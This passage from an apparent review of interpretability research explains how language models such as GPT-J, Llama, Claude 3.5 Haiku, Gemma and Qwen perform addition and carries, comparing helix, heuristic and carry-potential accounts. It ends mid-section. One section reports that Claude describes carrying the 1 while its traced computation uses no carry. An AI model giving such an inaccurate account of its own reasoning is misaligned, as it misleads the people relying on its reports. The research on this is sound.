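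Several controls support that claim. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers worked about as well on the remaining 20%. A helix fitted to the same vectors in shuffled order had no effect on the answer. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream harmed GPT-J about as much as removing the whole vector. However, the strongest principal component jumps once the numbers pass 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer from this that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, so their results may not extend to the larger operands that Nikankin and colleagues used.

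Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an almost perfect fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. But adding positions along that line gave the right result for fewer than 20% of the sums with an answer below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of these right. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles to make up for imprecise representations.

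### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe GPT-J's calculation in three stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

Most of the evidence comes from patching. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of those 20 mainly carry the operands. At some layers, a helix for $a+b$ with nine parameters describes the last token's vector better than 27 principal components. Patching can also separate each MLP's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. Up to layer 18 the effect is mostly indirect, which is consistent with these layers preparing something that later ones use. From layer 19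 it becomes more direct.

They then looked at single neurons. Keeping about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, and replacing the rest with averages still let the model answer 80% of the prompts. They modelled the input to each of these neurons, before its nonlinear function, as

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Bigl[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{T,t}\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\Bigr],$$

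with constants $c$ and $d$ fitted for each neuron. Inserting the fitted values gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones. The terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate up to layer 18, and the terms in $a+b$ dominate later.

The fit shows what the neurons receive, but not how the MLPs produce $\cos\frac{2\pi}{T}(a+b)$ from the separate waves for $a$ and $b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know. They suspect the MLPs use the trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues found, but they could not isolate these in the model. They also note that even a one-layer network can do this step in more than one way.

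This gap matters for their conclusion because the combining step is what makes the method a Clock. They take the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence that all three models use the algorithm. But if GPT-J stores numbers as helices, it would probably store 95 as a helix however it computed it. A bag of heuristics that favoured the right answer could produce the same helix at the last token. The helix for $a+b$ is therefore good evidence of how the model stores the result, but weaker evidence of how it computes it.

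The evidence is also weaker for Llama than for GPT-J or Pythia. The helix describes Llama's operands well, but the helix for $a+b$ has a smaller causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified method because its neurons multiply two weighted sums. They add that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

A year later, Feucht and colleagues filled part of this gap in Llama 3.1 8B. When the question is about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons they found in layer 18 have one factor that depends on the first operand and another that depends on the second. In one neuron with period 5, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron outputs the product of the two factors, and the identities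 require products of this kind.

The neurons of each period give the answer's position on a circle only in combination. For four hours after 18:00, they write arrows of different lengths and directions that add up to an arrow pointing at 22. This mechanism is quite close to the Clock, and it was found in the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark had the weakest case. On plain sums, however, all 28 neurons mix both operands in both factors, and the researchers offer only a hypothesis about why the split helps. They also think they missed some neurons with longer periods, because keeping only the 28 reduced accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers.

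### Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute made of 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a meaning people can recognise. The researchers then drew a graph of the features that led to the answer on that prompt.

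They found two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Nothing on either path corresponds to a carry. The first path determines the tens digit, and its estimate only has to fall between 90 and 100.

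Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table, because the model seems to have memorised that such sums end in 5. Ordinary neurons need some intermediate step of this sort, because a single neuron can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. It adds up what it receives about each operand and compares the total with a threshold, so if it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

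When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced how it produced 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before and no carry. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and having learned to add by a separate process. A model's own account of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses carries.

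The lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. It helps predict the end time of an astronomical measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and the year in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to add.

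The swap is good evidence that the last digit has its own path. But the graphs describe the substitute model, not Claude itself. The team says its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition is one of the successes they chose to present.

### One neuron under two descriptions

*Addition in Four Movements* puts the two accounts on opposite sides, with the Clock as evidence for an algorithm and the bag of heuristics as the opposing view. For many neurons the difference is only one of vocabulary. Take a neuron that is active when the result ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would model it as a reader of the circle of period 10. For a result $n$, the wave

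$$\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{10}$$

equals 1 when $n$ ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so a neuron that compares it with a threshold of 0.9 fits both descriptions exactly.

The same goes for some heuristics that don't look periodic. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe responds to additions whose result has a 6 in the tens place. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 64.5 exceeds 0.95 for exactly these results. Ranges such as 150 to 180 also need the helix's linear component, since a wave of period 100 can't distinguish them from 50 to 80. The neurons that fit the helix poorly, such as those for results divisible by 8 or 13, come from subtraction and multiplication, where the case for the Clock is weaker or absent.

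Whether the neurons belong to an organised calculation is still disputed. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, while in the Clock account the neurons of one period work together to compute one angle. The 28 neurons in Llama are evidence for organisation, since they fall into six groups, and each group responds to inputs with the same period as the waves it writes. One of the two parity neurons is active when an even and an odd number give an odd result, which makes it a heuristic neuron by any definition, but it is also one of the two neurons that form the period-2 circle.

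Whether to call this one algorithm is partly a matter of taste. The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects that a single name suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers find several interacting parts. Still, the two descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions, some of which researchers can test.

| | If the model uses the Clock | If it uses a bag of heuristics |
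|---|---|---|
| Sums it has never seen | right wherever both operands lie on the helix | right wherever enough rules cover the operands and the result, with possible gaps |
| Errors | the last digit is right and the size is wrong, more often where the circles are distorted | a number wins that satisfies most of the rules |
| Interventions | turning one operand's circle turns the answer's circle by the same angle, whatever the other operand is | removing a rule's neurons harms the sums that fit the rule |

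### What the tests have settled

The clean result on unseen sums is still from Nanda and colleagues, whose network learned from 30% of the questions and answered nearly all the rest correctly. Researchers can't easily repeat this with a language model, because its training text probably contains most sums of two-digit numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark held numbers out of their fit, but the model had seen those numbers in training, so their test is of the shape of the representation and not the model's ability to generalise.

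The evidence from language models is about new contexts instead. Claude applies its addition features to citations, and Llama applies its 28 neurons to months. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that such a general circuit gives reason to expect right answers on unseen examples, as long as the circuit still determines the output. That seems fair, but it doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because heuristics can generalize too. Naganna and colleagues found that heuristic neurons transfer between symbols, word problems and code, and a rule about last digits applies to every pair of numbers, including unseen pairs.

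GPT-J's errors are mainly useful for testing a third possibility, the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying. When GPT-J answers a sum with a wrong number, the number is 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Zhou and colleagues had seen similar errors, which could have come from dropped carries. If GPT-J dropped carries, its answers should be 10 too small mostly when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant link. Instead, the final logits have a strong wave of period 10, which also raises the logits of numbers 10 above and below the right answer. A slight general bias towards smaller numbers explains why the wrong answers are more often too small.

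Both accounts predict errors of 10, since a number that is off by 10 satisfies every rule about last digits and lies at the same point on every fast circle. The Clock also implies that damaged circles should cause mistakes. In line with this, *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites earlier work showing that how closely a model's representation of the output follows sine waves predicts how well it does arithmetic. This again concerns the format of the answer, though, and heuristic neurons that read a distorted format would fail too.

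Feucht and colleagues found something in Llama's mistakes that is easier to explain with a sequence of steps than with an unordered bag. They took questions about months that Llama gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, and inserted the activations into an addition prompt. In 63% of these cases the model then gave the correct sum, here 30. So it had often added correctly and failed later, when turning the number into a month. They also learned which directions in the residual stream hold the starting month and which hold the result. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as intended in over 95% of cases. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 points lower, and swapping the result worked almost every time. The operands thus give way to the result at one identifiable place. (This describes the order of the steps around the addition, and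 the addition itself could still consist of many small rules.)

The prediction about interventions, which would best separate the two accounts, has been only partly tested. Levy and Geva rotated an operand's circles with limited success, but their second operand was always 0. Feucht and colleagues rotated the circles of the sum, after the model had already combined the operands. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues confirm the prediction in the last column of the table, but the Clock account implies much the same result, because removing the neurons that read one part of a circle should also harm the sums that fall on that part.

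The methods may push researchers towards one account or the other. Lindsey and colleagues trained their substitute model to use few features at a time, which could split a smooth rotation into separate entries such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves, which can approximate a table of last digits. Researchers could get round both problems by giving the model an operand that lies between two digits, say at 234° on the circle of period 10, halfway between 6 and 7. If the model adds angles, then adding 9 should move the answer to 198°, halfway between 5 and 6. If it looks up pairs of digits, the answer should stay near 5 or 6, or the entries for both should respond weakly.

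## Carries in pretrained models that write a sum digit by digit

Gemma, Mistral and Qwen write one digit at a time, so in 147 + 255 = 402 they have to get the 4 right before they write anything else. The later digits are easier because the 0 depends only on the tens and the units, and the 2 only on the units. The digits already written also help. The hundreds digits add up to 3, so a 4 in the answer means that a carry arrived from the tens. Since the tens digits add up to 9, there must also have been a carry from the units. A model that attends to its own answer can therefore get the carry for the tens digit without adding 7 and 5 again. But if it has written a 3 instead of the 4, it can't go back and correct it.

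The best small adders resolve every carry before they write the first answer digit. Pretrained models make more mistakes, and several groups have used those mistakes to work out how far to the right the models look for carries.

### A rule that looks one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that pretrained models check only the next column. The model adds up that column and considers the smallest and the largest carry that could come into it. If both lead to the same carry out of the column, the model uses that carry. If they don't, it picks one at random. With $n$ operands the largest carry is $c_{\max}=\lfloor 9n/10\rfloor$, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four, and the estimated carry into column $k$ is

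$$\tilde r_{k-1}\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{s_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{s_{k-1}+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\},$$

with equal chances for the two values.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so a carry of 1 reaches the hundreds whatever the units digits are, and the rule correctly writes 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1, and the rule writes 3 half the time and 4 the other half.

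Baeumel and colleagues predict the accuracy of the first digit by counting column sums. Two digits can have 19 different sums, and the rule leaves the carry uncertain only when the sum is 9. A guess is then right half the time, so they expect an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%. Four digits can have 37 different sums, and nine of them (7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29) leave the carry uncertain, so the expected accuracy is 87.8%.

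This calculation wrongly treats all column sums as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 10% of the time, more often than to any other number. The last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, and with $n$ operands the rule has to guess on $n-1$ of those digits. Its accuracy on random digits is therefore $1-(n-1)/20$, which is 95% for two operands and 85% for four.

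The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers for each number of operands. Each pair of measurements below gives the result with no worked example in the prompt, then the result with one.

| Operands | Rule, all column sums equally likely | Rule, random digits | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6%, 97.5% | 97.1%, 98.0% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2%, 81.4% | 83.4%, 90.7% |

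For two operands, the measurements are close to both predictions. This is weak evidence for the rule, because any method that is always right when the next column is decided, and sometimes right when it is undecided, will score between 90% and 100%. For four operands, the measurements fit the predictions less closely. Baeumel and colleagues regard the rule as an upper bound on what these models can do, but Gemma with a worked example exceeds it.

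A model could also exceed that accuracy without looking at any more columns. Four random digits in the units column produce a carry of 3 only about 2% of the time, so when the next column sums to 17, a model should predict that the carry won't bring the total to 20. Always making the likelier guess from the same one-column view would give an accuracy of about 95% on four operands.

The rule doesn't explain all the errors with four operands either. The units digit of the answer needs no carry, but without a worked example Mistral gets it right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%. These models evidently have difficulty adding four digits in one column, apart from any difficulty with carries.

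### What the undecided columns reveal

A better test uses five sets of 100 two-operand sums, one for each way a carry can or cannot reach the hundreds. The table gives the accuracy of the hundreds digit.

| Situation | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry anywhere | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
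| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

The models fail almost only where the tens digits sum to 9, which strongly supports the claim that undecided columns are the problem. But they get 71% to 86% of these sums right, compared with the about 50% they would get by guessing the carry at random.

Mistral and Gemma must both get some information from the units column when they write the hundreds digit, though not enough to be reliable. A bias towards one of the answers can't account for the difference. If a model had no information about the units and assumed a carry in a share $p$ of the undecided cases, it would be right on a share $p$ of the sums in the fourth row and $1-p$ of those in the fifth. The two would add up to 100%, but Mistral's figures add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%.

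Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream as the model wrote the hundreds digit. In Gemma and Mistral, the probes recovered the tens digit of the answer much more often than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer. The researchers conclude that the models disregard the units. However, a network can hold the carry from the units without holding the units digit of the answer, since 7 + 5 and 8 + 8 both carry 1 but end in different digits.

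They also tested Llama 3, which reads and writes numbers in groups of three digits, on sums of six-digit numbers. In 111,721 + 111,435, the hundreds digits carry by themselves, and Llama writes the thousands digit correctly. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits sum to 9 and only carry because of a carry from the tens. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this, and they infer that Llama also looks just one digit ahead.

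Another explanation is that Llama only estimates the size of the lower half, as the Fourier and helix accounts suggest. Llama reads 382 and 634 as whole numbers, which produce a carry if their sum reaches 1,000. Their sum is 1,016, and every sum in the hard set lies between 1,000 and 1,098, while the easy example, 721 + 435, comes to 1,156. A model that only estimated the size would also fail on the hard set and succeed on the easy one.

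### Probes for the carry and for the right answer

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) probed for carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets 99.7% of three-digit sums right. He trained a separate linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers on the vector at the end of the prompt. For each decimal place, he built a set of 1,000 sums, half of them with a carry there. Probe accuracy for all three carries starts to climb around layer 14 and is close to 100% by layer 19.

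Probes distinguishing ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, also came close to 100% accuracy at layer 19, whereas probes for the individual digits of the answer became reliable only after about layer 28. The logit lens first ranked the right answer highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. Yan describes this as an ordered, computation-like process in which the carries and the sum appear before the model prepares the output.

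The carries and the sum become readable at the same depth, however, so the probes may get the carries from the sum. In the units column, for example, the carry is

$$r_0=\frac{a_0+b_0-c_0}{10},$$

which is (7 + 5 − 2)/10 = 1 for 147 + 255. A linear probe may be able to calculate this from the digits even if the network never computed a carry. Yan notes that his evidence is only correlational and names activation patching and ablation as the next step.

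Llama 3 also writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it must compute every carry by the end of the prompt. Yan found a largely similar order of steps in Mistral 7B, which writes one digit per token, though at somewhat different layers.

A different kind of probe shows what a digit-by-digit model knows when it makes a mistake. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums and collected 800 of them, balanced between right and wrong answers. They trained one set of probes on the vector at the equals sign to predict the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct hundreds digit. In the last four or five layers, the probes for the model's own digit reached about 92%, and the probes for the correct digit also exceeded 90%. (Probes that treat digits as points on a circle did about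 as well as small neural networks, while a probe that fits a straight line failed.)

Half of the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that copied the model's answer would have scored about 50% on the correct digit. The vectors must contain information about the right answer that the model doesn't use when it answers.

The probes could have done the addition themselves, using operand digits still in the vector. Sun and colleagues checked this by probing for the operands at layer 5, where the probes for the sum did not yet work. Small neural networks recovered each of the six operand digits there with at least 88% accuracy. If the probes could compute the sum from the operand digits alone, they should have worked at layer 5 too.

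The check is useful but not conclusive, because a probe trained on 560 sums may be unable to learn addition from scratch but still able to finish a calculation that the network has nearly completed. The researchers think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model's output stage fails to decode fully, than that they find a clean copy of the right answer.

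This information is good enough to detect errors. One detector flagged an error when the two kinds of probe disagreed, and another was a single classifier trained to predict errors directly. Both were right over 90% of the time on plain sums. They were also around 85% accurate on the addition steps that Gemma wrote while solving word problems, although they had been trained only on plain sums. Fixing the errors was harder. A detector picked out 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. Told that each step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, the model corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps, about 21 of them, and left all 22 right ones unchanged.

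### The carry potential

The results so far suggest that the models have an imprecise version of the carry, good enough in clear cases and unreliable in close ones. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, turn this into a formula. They define the carry potential of a column as what the columns to its right add up to, measured in units of that column:

$$\Phi_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{s_{k-j}}{10^{j}},\qquad r_{k-1}=\lfloor\Phi_k\rfloor .$$

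In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential of the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651. (The same number comes from adding the lower parts directly, since 23 + 92 + 36 = 151.)

Schoolbook addition keeps only the whole number 1 and discards the rest. Wen and colleagues propose that language models estimate the potential itself, with some noise, and then round it down. If $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model uses the carry $\lfloor\Phi_k+\varepsilon\rfloor$. Let $\delta$ be the part of $\Phi_k$ after the decimal point, and $Q(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The chance of a wrong carry is then

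$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the chance that noise pushes the estimate below the true carry, and the second is the chance that noise pushes it up to the next whole number. The curve is high near whole numbers and almost zero halfway between them, so the researchers compare its shape to a bathtub.

They tested it on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit at a time, and they stopped it at its first wrong digit, so that every digit they analysed followed a correct beginning. Off-by-one errors were indeed common when the potential was near 1 or 2 and rarest near 1.5. The best-fitting curve has $\sigma\approx0.05$ and an $R^2$ of 0.80. With that value, the formula gives these chances of a wrong carry:

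| Carry potential | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 16% |
| 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 50% |

One of their examples, with longer operands, is 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060. Qwen wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9 where an 8 belongs. The digits in that column sum to 18, and the lower parts of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so the potential is 0.899 and the carry is 0. A carry of 1 would have given the 9.

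### How the potential compares with the lookahead rule

The formula covers the cases that are hard for the one-column rule. When the tens digits of two three-digit numbers sum to 9, the potential of the hundreds column is 0.9 plus a hundredth of the sum of the units digits, so it lies between 0.90 and 1.08. An undecided column is one whose potential is close to a threshold.

Within this range, the one-column rule predicts 50% accuracy throughout, whereas the noise formula predicts many errors at 147 + 255, where the potential is 1.02, and few at 149 + 259, where it is 1.08. Averaged over random units digits, and with $\sigma=0.05$, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 69% when the units carry and 76% when they don't. On such sums, Mistral scored 77% and 71% respectively, and Gemma 81% and 86%. The agreement is only rough, and $\sigma$ comes from a different model and longer sums, but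 the noise formula is much closer to the measurements than the one-column rule is. Plotting the errors of Mistral and Gemma against the units sum could show which account is right.

For random digits, the noise model predicts an average error rate of $2\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is 4% for $\sigma=0.05$. But in the correction experiments, Qwen3-4B got about 14% of its digits wrong, and 93% of the errors that Wen and colleagues classified were off by one. Either many of the errors have causes other than noise near a threshold, or large deviations are more common than a normal distribution predicts. The plot used for the fit also leaves out ranges of the potential with few examples.

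The curve has the same shape in other settings. The fitted $\sigma$ rises to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and to 0.25 for sums of five. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula predicts errors in almost 5% of cases even when the potential is exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and Gemma 3 4B on 10-digit numbers also make most of their errors near the thresholds, with $\sigma$ at about 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. The leading digit and the units digit don't follow the pattern, as expected for the units digit because it receives no carry.

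Wen and colleagues also looked at small adders from Quirke and colleagues' study and found that one that had not finished training made bathtub-type errors. They take this as a sign that a specialised model can use a continuous carry at an intermediate stage and then drop it as training converges.

### Drawings of the last layer

The error curve describes the model's behaviour. To study its internal representations, Wen and colleagues extracted vectors from Qwen3-4B's last layer, just before the output stage, at the point where it writes the fifth digit of the answer. They chose the sums so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 into that digit were equally common. They then mapped the vectors onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.

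In the drawing, the vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes, and each cluster splits into strands for the three possible carries. Points whose column sums end in the same digit form a thread that runs through neighbouring clusters. The thread for column sums ending in 1, for example, passes through the clusters for 1 (carry 0), 2 (carry 1) and 3 (carry 2). Wen and colleagues call these threads iso-raw-sum trajectories. Wrong answers lie mostly in the gaps between clusters, so the researchers describe an error as a slip along a thread into the neighbouring digit.

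UMAP can create gaps and curves that don't exist in the original space, so its picture needs checking with other methods. t-SNE, which also preserves neighbourhoods, shows the same strands. Principal component analysis doesn't, but its first two components capture only 18% of the variation. The most useful check is in the full space of 2,560 dimensions, where a vector's distance from a reference cluster on its thread changes steadily with the carry potential for nearly all of the ten threads. The exceptions are the threads for column sums ending in 8 and 9, where a carry takes the digit from 9 to 0 and the clusters for those two digits are not neighbours.

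These vectors have to separate by digit, because the output stage reads the digit from them. It is more interesting that they also separate by carry, because the model no longer needs the carry once it has the digit.

Probes that use the full vectors agree with the drawing. On balanced data, a probe recovered the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy, the carry with 96.8%, the digit the model was about to write with 98.8%, and the correct digit with 94.9%. A separate probe, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, recovered the whole column sum 89% of the time. Wen and colleagues infer from this that most errors come from the carry, though they acknowledge that some come from adding the column.

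### Interventions on the last layer

Wen and colleagues tested whether position along a thread determines the digit by changing some of the vectors. They took columns whose sum ends in 3, where a carry of 1 gives a 4 and a carry of 2 gives a 5. They averaged the vectors for each case and used the difference between the averages as a direction from "4 with carry 1" to "5 with carry 2". They then added a multiple $\alpha$ of this direction to the vectors of four sums and recorded how large $\alpha$ had to be before the digit changed.

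| Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Carry potential | Push that changed the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 |

The two wrong answers flipped more easily than the two right ones, as the account predicts. Wen and colleagues conclude that a continuous direction, similar to a carry, controls the model's decision.

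The experiment supports a weaker claim. The direction leads from vectors that make the model write 4 to vectors that make it write 5, so a push along it should raise the score of 5 whether or not it has anything to do with carries. The researchers could separate the two possibilities by applying the same direction to a column sum ending in 6 with a carry of 1, where the model writes 7. If the direction represents the carry, the answer should become 8. If it only represents "5 instead of 4", the push should favour 5 over 4 and do little for 8.

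The steering experiment also changed the vectors late in the network. Probes at every layer of Qwen3-4B show that the column sum and the correct digit can barely be read until layer 24 of 36, where both suddenly become readable. The error of the probe for the potential drops at the same layer. The logit lens finds the digit only from layer 30. If the network combines a column sum with a carry, it probably does so between layers 24 and 30, before the point where the experiment intervened. Wen and colleagues say they have not traced the calculation to a circuit.

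| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vectors with the same column sum form threads through neighbouring digit clusters | two-dimensional drawings of the last layer, with support from distances in the full space |
| Wrong answers lie between the clusters | the same drawings, and distances for one column sum |
| Errors are most common near whole-number potentials | counts of wrong answers, without reference to the network's activations |
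| The correct column sum and carry often survive in the vector when the answer is wrong | probes |
| Moving a vector along a thread changes the digit | steering of the last layer, reported for four sums |

### Using the potential to correct errors

If the last layer often holds the right column sum and a decent estimate of the potential even when the model errs, a program can compare them with the digit that the model is about to write. Wen and colleagues built such a program from two small neural networks that read the last layer. One predicts the last digit of the column sum, $\hat s$, and the other predicts the carry potential, $\hat\Phi$. The program considers every carry that results from rounding down a number between $\hat\Phi-0.1$ and $\hat\Phi+0.1$. If the model's digit equals the last digit of $\hat s$ plus one of these carries, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise it replaces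 the digit with

$$(\hat s+\lfloor\hat\Phi\rfloor)\bmod 10 .$$

In the long sum above, the model wrote a 9 instead of an 8. The column sum ends in 8. If the second network estimates the potential at 0.85, the allowed range is 0.75 to 0.95, so the only possible carry is 0 and the program replaces the 9 with an 8. If the estimate were 0.93, the range would reach 1.03, a carry of 1 would also be possible, and the program would keep the 9.

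The tolerance of 0.1 protects correct digits in close cases. Without it, the program corrected 44% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B's answers but preserved only 94% of the correct ones, and the share of completely correct sums fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. With it, the program corrected 30% of the wrong digits and preserved 98% of the correct ones. The researchers compared this with a simpler method that replaces the model's digit with the prediction of a single network trained to find the correct digit.

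| Model and operands | Measure | Model alone | Carry-potential check | Simple replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three 10-digit numbers | digits right | 86.3% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| | whole sums right | 28.1% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, three 10-digit numbers | digits right | 72.9% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| | whole sums right | 31.7% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, three 12-digit numbers | digits right | 93.3% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
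| | whole sums right | 56.3% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

The gains are modest, and simple replacement does better in two of the three models. Wen and colleagues value the check mainly as causal evidence for their account, because it relies on the model's internal consistency, whereas simple replacement relies on outside supervision. The distinction is doubtful, since both networks in the check learned from the true column sums and potentials. The program also overwrites the output without changing anything the model computes with. Its success, like that of the probes by Sun and colleagues, shows that the vector contains more information than the model uses.

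With no tolerance in the check, two networks that predict the column sum and the carry got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the predicted carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the predicted column sum with the true one raised it to only 90.5%. The carry information is therefore less reliable than the column information, which is consistent with the idea that carries cause most errors.

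### When the model writes out its steps

Many current models work through a sum column by column before answering, writing each carry as text, for example "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1". Such a model can read the carry from its own output and doesn't need a precise internal estimate of it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies whether the carry is still present inside the network in this case and whether the model uses that internal carry.

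Dalton chose the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct because its developers published the model after each stage of post-training, the training that follows pretraining on text. They first trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it to prefer the better of two answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could verify as correct. Dalton gave all three versions sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

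He compared probes only between the first and last versions. He trained linear probes for the carry into a column, the carry out of it and the answer digit, at every layer and at three places: the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the written steps, and the answer digit. The probes for the two carries worked about equally well in both versions and at most layers and places, with a slight drop in the middle of the written steps. So reinforcement learning did not make the carry noticeably easier or harder to read with a linear probe.

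Dalton then tried to change the carry. He paired problems that differ in the carry into one column, chosen so that the change should alter only that column's answer digit. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not control the carry. Distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems, produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the first version and 12.5% for the last. Activation patching, which replaced the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before the column calculation, never produced it.

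These negative results cover only particular layers and positions, and Dalton doesn't conclude that the model makes no use of an internal carry. The network may spread the carry over many places or store it in a form that linear methods can't isolate, or the interventions may have missed the right location. Still, the results contrast sharply with those from the probes, which read the carry at nearly every layer.

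The written steps seem to matter more after reinforcement learning. Dalton had each of three versions of the model answer using steps written by another version. All three were more accurate with the final version's steps than with those of either earlier version, and they performed about equally well when given the same steps. The last stage of training apparently improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

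He also blocked the model's attention to parts of the written steps while it continued its answer. Blocking the line that applies a carry was hardly more disruptive than blocking a random line, probably because the line before it had already stated the carry. In the final version, blocking both lines changed the affected digit significantly more often than blocking two random lines, but in the first version the difference was within the margin of error. Blocking both lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the damage doesn't come only from the missing carry.

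The comparison between stages is limited because they differ in training data as well as method, and because Dalton studied only sums where the model finished its answer. The final version sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer, mostly on six-digit sums, so the analysis leaves out some of the cases where its written steps helped least.

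## Running sums in a transformer that learned four-digit multiplication

In implicit chain of thought, researchers train a model on written steps, like those in Dalton's study, and gradually remove the steps until the model gives the answer directly. Bai and colleagues used this method to train a very small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without error. An identical network trained in the ordinary way failed. They compared the internals of the two networks, looking for the running sum of each column.

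### Why the middle digits depend on most of the input

One of their examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. From the units up, the calculation runs like this:

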